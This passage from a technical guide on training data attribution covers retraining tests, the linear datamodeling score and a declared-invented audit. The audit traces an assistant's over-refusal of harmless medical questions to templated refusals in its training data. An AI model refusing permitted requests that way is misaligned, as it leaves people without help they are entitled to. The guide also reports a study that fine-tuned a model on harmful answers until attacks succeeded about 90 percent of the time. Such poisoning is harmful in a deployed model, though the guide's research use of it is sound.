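The close match seems to matter. When the harmless examples came from the two looser rewordings instead, refusals on Koala rose to 54.6 and 60.3 percent. A model can probably tell Alpaca's instructions from harmful prompts by style alone, but a trigger and its original differ mainly in intent.

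If this account is right, an attribution of over-refusal may rank appropriate refusals highest. Deleting them would reduce over-refusal but also weaken safety. Adding a harmless counterpart to each would preserve the refusals and teach the model when not to refuse.

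## How can an attribution be checked?

In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) call reading a list of the most influential examples a useful but subjective sanity check, because the training images that most resemble a test image can look convincing without having affected its prediction. A stronger check is to retrain the model on changed data and compare its behavior with what the scores predicted.

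### Retraining without one example

The most literal test is leave-one-out retraining, which measures the effect of removing a single example. Influence scores for neural networks often fail it. Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, for each of five networks that classify handwritten digits. The correlation between the estimated and actual changes in test loss ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 when they retrained from the original starting parameters, and from −0.28 to 0.51 when they continued from the trained ones. With only 20 deletions per network, most of these correlations can't be distinguished from zero.

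The same scores had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with the proximal Bregman response, the local shift that influence functions approximate in a network. To compute that response, one continues training with the model's own predictions as labels, while raising the loss on the deleted example and penalizing changes to the parameters. This takes less computation than training from scratch, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses the response as the reference for groups of examples too. Comparing scores with the response is a good test of the curvature approximation and the linear extrapolation, but it doesn't test whether the scores predict the effect of retraining without the example.

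### Variation between training runs

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large data set changes the outcome very slightly, while a new random initialization or data order can change it a lot.

Suppose a model's refusal rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With m runs that include a training example and m that leave it out, the standard error of the difference in mean refusal rate is 3√(2/m) points. For the effect to be twice the standard error, each side needs 7,200 runs if the effect is 0.1 points and eight runs if it is 3 points.

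In one experiment, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found almost no correlation between predicted and actual outcomes for individual runs, but a very high correlation when both were averaged over many random seeds. Fixing the seed doesn't eliminate the variation between runs, because removing an example can shift the step at which later examples appear, and small differences can grow until training ends with very different parameters.

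Distributional attribution treats a trained model as one draw from the distribution of models that a data set and training procedure could produce. It measures how removing an example changes that distribution, including its spread. In a small regression task, removing one point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing its neighbor shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. Similarly, a model's refusal rate might average 40 percent with or without some example, but stay near 40 percent in every run with the example and split between 10 and 70 percent without it.

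Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, adding the parameter change estimated by influence functions to each trained model gives approximate samples from the distribution of models trained without the example. The conditions include convergence to a local minimum. The researchers also deleted 5,000 CIFAR-10 images to improve an image classifier. Accuracy rose more, on average, when they chose the images by scores averaged over ten seeds than when they chose them separately for each seed. This suggests that scores from a single run partly reflect that run's noise.

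Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, found that a training example's effect on a prediction rarely stands out from this noise. They recommend trusting an attribution only when the effect does stand out.

### Removing a group

Removing many examples at once has a larger effect, so detecting it takes fewer training runs. The retraining test compares removing the top-ranked group with removing random groups of the same size, because removing any data changes how long the model trains and what mix of examples it sees.

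The random groups should also resemble the chosen group. If the top 500 examples are all refusals, removing them will probably lower the refusal rate more than removing 500 random examples, even if the ranking among refusals is worthless. Removing 500 other refusals of similar length is a fairer comparison.

A group can fail this test and still have influenced the model if similar examples remain in the training data, as they did with the bad advice that Paulo and colleagues studied. A group can also pass because of only a few of its examples. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) includes a variant called the brittleness test, which counts how many top-ranked examples must be removed before a prediction flips. That count depends partly on how close the prediction already was to flipping.

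### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS) to test a whole set of scores at once:

1. Draw m random subsets of the training data, each containing the same fraction of it, often half.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure the behavior function f.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between these sums and the measured values of f.

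If τᵢ is the score of example i, and S₁ to Sₘ are the subsets, then

LDS = rank correlation, over j = 1 to m, of f(model trained on Sⱼ) with the sum of τᵢ over all i in Sⱼ

A score of 1 means the sums put the subsets in exactly the right order. Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 models are enough, if one averages over many test examples. Scores can be very low in practice. For a CIFAR classifier, *ExPLAIND* (2025) reports 0.06 for its own method and 0.05 for both TracIn and TRAK.

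A method can get a high LDS despite serious errors at the top of its ranking, because the many ordinary examples usually account for more of the variance across random subsets than the few extreme ones do. Each example is in half of the subsets, so one with a true effect of c adds c²/4 to the variance of the outcome. Suppose 10,000 ordinary examples have effects of +1 or −1, and one outlier has an effect of 20. The ordinary examples add 2,500 to the variance and the outlier adds 100. A method that scores every ordinary example perfectly but gives the outlier a score of zero still gets an LDS of about √(2500/2600), or 0.98. A method that wrongly gives a score of 20 to an example with no effect can get the same LDS. The error becomes obvious only when outliers account for much of the variance, as with 50 such outliers, where missing them all would lower the LDS to below 0.6.

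Random subsets also rarely leave out a whole group of similar examples. A random half of the data has about a one in a million chance of omitting all 20 copies of a refusal, so the LDS barely measures the effect of removing them all. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) rejects the LDS for a similar reason, since removing half the images still leaves many examples of a common attribute. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) adds that two different patterns of joint effects can have identical individual scores, in which case the LDS can't distinguish the two patterns.

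Some evidence suggests that this matters less when comparing methods. *LoRIF* (2026) compared the LDS with the tail-patch score, the one-step training test that Chang and colleagues used for TrackStar, applied to all the top-ranked examples at once. Methods that did well on one generally did well on the other, except for a method based on similar internal representations. This supports using the LDS to choose a method, but it doesn't validate any particular top 20. A method can also identify the most influential examples while misestimating how influential they are. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows that TRAK's linear approximation introduces substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from uninfluential ones, unless the gradients are compressed too much. The proof covers models with fewer parameters than training examples.

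All of these tests take a lot of computation. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) says they usually require hundreds or even thousands of retrained models.

### Recovering a known cause

Researchers can also plant a cause and check whether a method finds it. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on a few harmful answers mixed with harmless ones. Attacks on the model succeeded 0.24 percent of the time before fine-tuning, about 90 percent after fine-tuning on a mixed data set, and 0.48 percent after fine-tuning on harmless data alone, so the harmful examples caused the increase.

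The table gives the percentage of harmful outputs for which each method ranked a harmful training example first. LiSSA and DataInf approximate the influence function.

| Method | 50% of data harmful | 25% harmful | 8% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 95.0 | 29.2 | 0.1 |
| LiSSA | 95.0 | 40.8 | 0.3 |
| DataInf | 92.5 | 52.5 | 7.3 |
| Representation similarity | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.7 |

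When 8 percent of the data was harmful, none of the three gradient-based methods did better than picking an example at random. For an answer about insider trading, DataInf ranked a text on recycling paper first, and the other two ranked an explanation of linear regression first. Representation similarity, which compares the model's internal activations on two texts, ranked instructions for stealing an identity first. The gradient-based methods did better on Mistral 7B, but were still right at most 21 percent of the time at the lowest share of harmful data.

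Li and colleagues suggest three causes. The inverse curvature matrix is hard to approximate in a model of this size, and fine-tuning may stop before the model converges. The third cause, which they consider the most fundamental, is that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which don't necessarily correspond to changes in behavior.

Results below chance suggest a systematic error as well as noise. The formulas that Li and colleagues give don't scale gradients to equal length, so harmful examples that the model had learned well would get low scores. The low-loss penalty described earlier had the same effect on planted images, and normalizing fixed it. Li and colleagues' other tests also favor similarity, because they counted a method as correct when it returned a training example from the query's category, such as the same emotion, without retraining to check that this example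 mattered most.

### Isolating a property

Sindlinger and colleagues carried out a more controlled test on pretraining data. They studied four grammatical patterns, and facts that link two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. For each property, they did the following:

1. Separate the training sentences that have the property from those that don't.
2. Train one model on all the sentences and another on only those without the property. Keep the test questions that only the first model gets right.
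3. Score a sample of about 5 million sentences for their influence on those questions, and count how many of the top ten have the property.

The study trained GPT-2 models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens and compared gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction. The second step worked well for most of the grammar. With the most training data, removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy on words like "anymore", which normally need a negative, from 86 to 54 percent. Filtering lowered accuracy on facts by less than 4 points, so the facts were harder to isolate.

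The table gives the highest share of top-ten sentences that any of the three methods achieved on the models trained with the most data.

| Property | Example | Share with the property |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars | up to 86% |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore | up to 51% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | up to 30% |
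| Facts, general corpus | Warsaw, capital of Poland | up to 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Warsaw, capital of Poland | up to 26% |

K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. But BM25, a standard keyword search, found reflexive pronouns perfectly and matched the best method on questions. For reflexives and words that need a negative, the methods needed to measure influence on the contrast between a correct sentence and an incorrect one, not just on the correct sentence.

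Many of the other top sentences were relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". With facts from Wikipedia, 66 percent of K-FAC's top sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19 percent mentioned both. Another problem was fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues think normalizing gradients to equal length, which removes some outliers, introduces these by giving one mention a lot of weight in a very short text.

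The study did not include retraining without the top ten sentences, so a sentence that lacks the property may still have affected the model's behavior. It also used only one seed. The design would work well for studying refusals, since one could filter out every refusal on a topic. It would be harder to apply to a value, which a model may learn from sentences that no filter would catch.

Agreement between methods is weaker evidence for an attribution than any of these tests. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models. Scores agreed moderately between methods of the same kind, such as two based on gradients, but little between methods of different kinds, where the level of agreement depended on the task. Two gradient methods that return the same list of training points may therefore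 share the same error.

### A procedure for a value or a refusal

The procedure below is a synthesis of the tests and failures covered so far, not an established protocol.

| Step | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Score a contrast, such as a refusal minus a helpful answer to the same request | Examples that match only the topic, language or style |
| 2. Average the scores over several seeds | Rankings that fit the noise of one run |
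| 3. Report the residual and leverage of every top example | Outliers that affect everything the model does |
| 4. Compare the raw and normalized rankings | Outliers in the raw ranking, and short fragments in the normalized one |
| 5. Group near-duplicates and score each group | Templated examples that each get a low score |
| 6. Remove the top group, rescore and repeat | Groups that mask one another |
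| 7. Retrain without each group, and without matched random groups | Scores that don't predict removal effects |
| 8. Repeat the analysis without the top few examples | Conclusions that depend on a handful of examples |

In a neural network, step 3 can use the loss and the self-influence. For a value, step 1 can use the judge-weighted contrast described earlier.

### An invented refusal audit

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company fine-tunes an assistant on 20,000 examples, and the assistant refuses 40 percent of harmless questions about medicine doses. The refusal rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

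The auditors train the model ten times, score every example for its influence on whether the model refuses instead of helping, and average the scores. Six of the 20 highest-scoring examples are garbled posts from a medical forum. Their losses are about five times the median, and their self-influence is about 200 times the median. These six posts hold 33 percent of the total positive score, and the rest of the forum holds 2 percent. Someone who added up the scores by source would attribute 35 percent of the influence to the forum. Without the six posts, the forum holds 3 percent of the remaining score.

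In the normalized ranking, five of the six posts drop out of the top 20, and several refusals with the same wording replace them. The auditors find 300 refusals that use this template. When they remove all 300 and rescore, a second template, with 100 refusals, rises to the top.

They then retrain the model ten times without each group and ten times without matched random groups. They match the templates with refusals of similar length on other topics, and the six posts with other forum posts.

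| Examples removed | Refusal rate | Rate without a matched group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 garbled posts | 39% | 40% | 1 point |
| 300 refusals, first template | 31% | 37% | 6 points |
| 100 refusals, second template | 38% | 39% | 1 point |
| 400 refusals, both templates | 14% | 36% | 22 points |

With ten runs on each side, the standard error of a difference is about 1.3 points, so the auditors can't detect a difference much below 2.7. Removing the garbled posts has no detectable effect, although they had a third of the positive score. Removing only the second template also seems to matter little. But removing both templates has an effect of 22 points, while their separate effects add up to only 7, so the templates mask each other.

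Finally, the auditors put the ten highest-scoring templated refusals back and remove only the other 390. The refusal rate is 15 percent, almost the same as before, so the result doesn't depend on those ten. The audit takes 100 fine-tuning runs.

### What each outcome supports

Other results would have supported different conclusions:

| Outcome | What the auditors may conclude |
|---|---|
| Removing a group has more effect than removing matched groups | The group contributes to the behavior under this training procedure. Some of its members may contribute nothing, and other groups may contribute too. |
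| Removing a group has no more effect than removing matched groups | Any extra effect is too small for the test to detect while the other data remain. Similar examples may be compensating, so the auditors should rescore without the group or try rewriting its answers. |
| Two groups have little effect separately and a large one together | Each group can sustain the behavior without the other, and neither group's separate effect measures its importance. |
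| A few examples account for most of the effect | The conclusion is about those examples, not their source. Someone should read them for errors. |
| The effect differs widely between seeds | The data change how likely the behavior is. The auditors should report the whole range of results and not only the average. |
| Refusals of dangerous requests fall as well | The group also teaches appropriate refusals, so deleting it would make the model less safe. |

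Even the clearest of these results describes only what the data and training procedure tend to produce. The deployed model is a single run, and another run on the same data might have refused for somewhat different reasons. The auditors could therefore say that the two templates raise the refusal rate of models trained this way about 22 points more than other refusals do, but not that the templates caused the deployed model to refuse any particular question.
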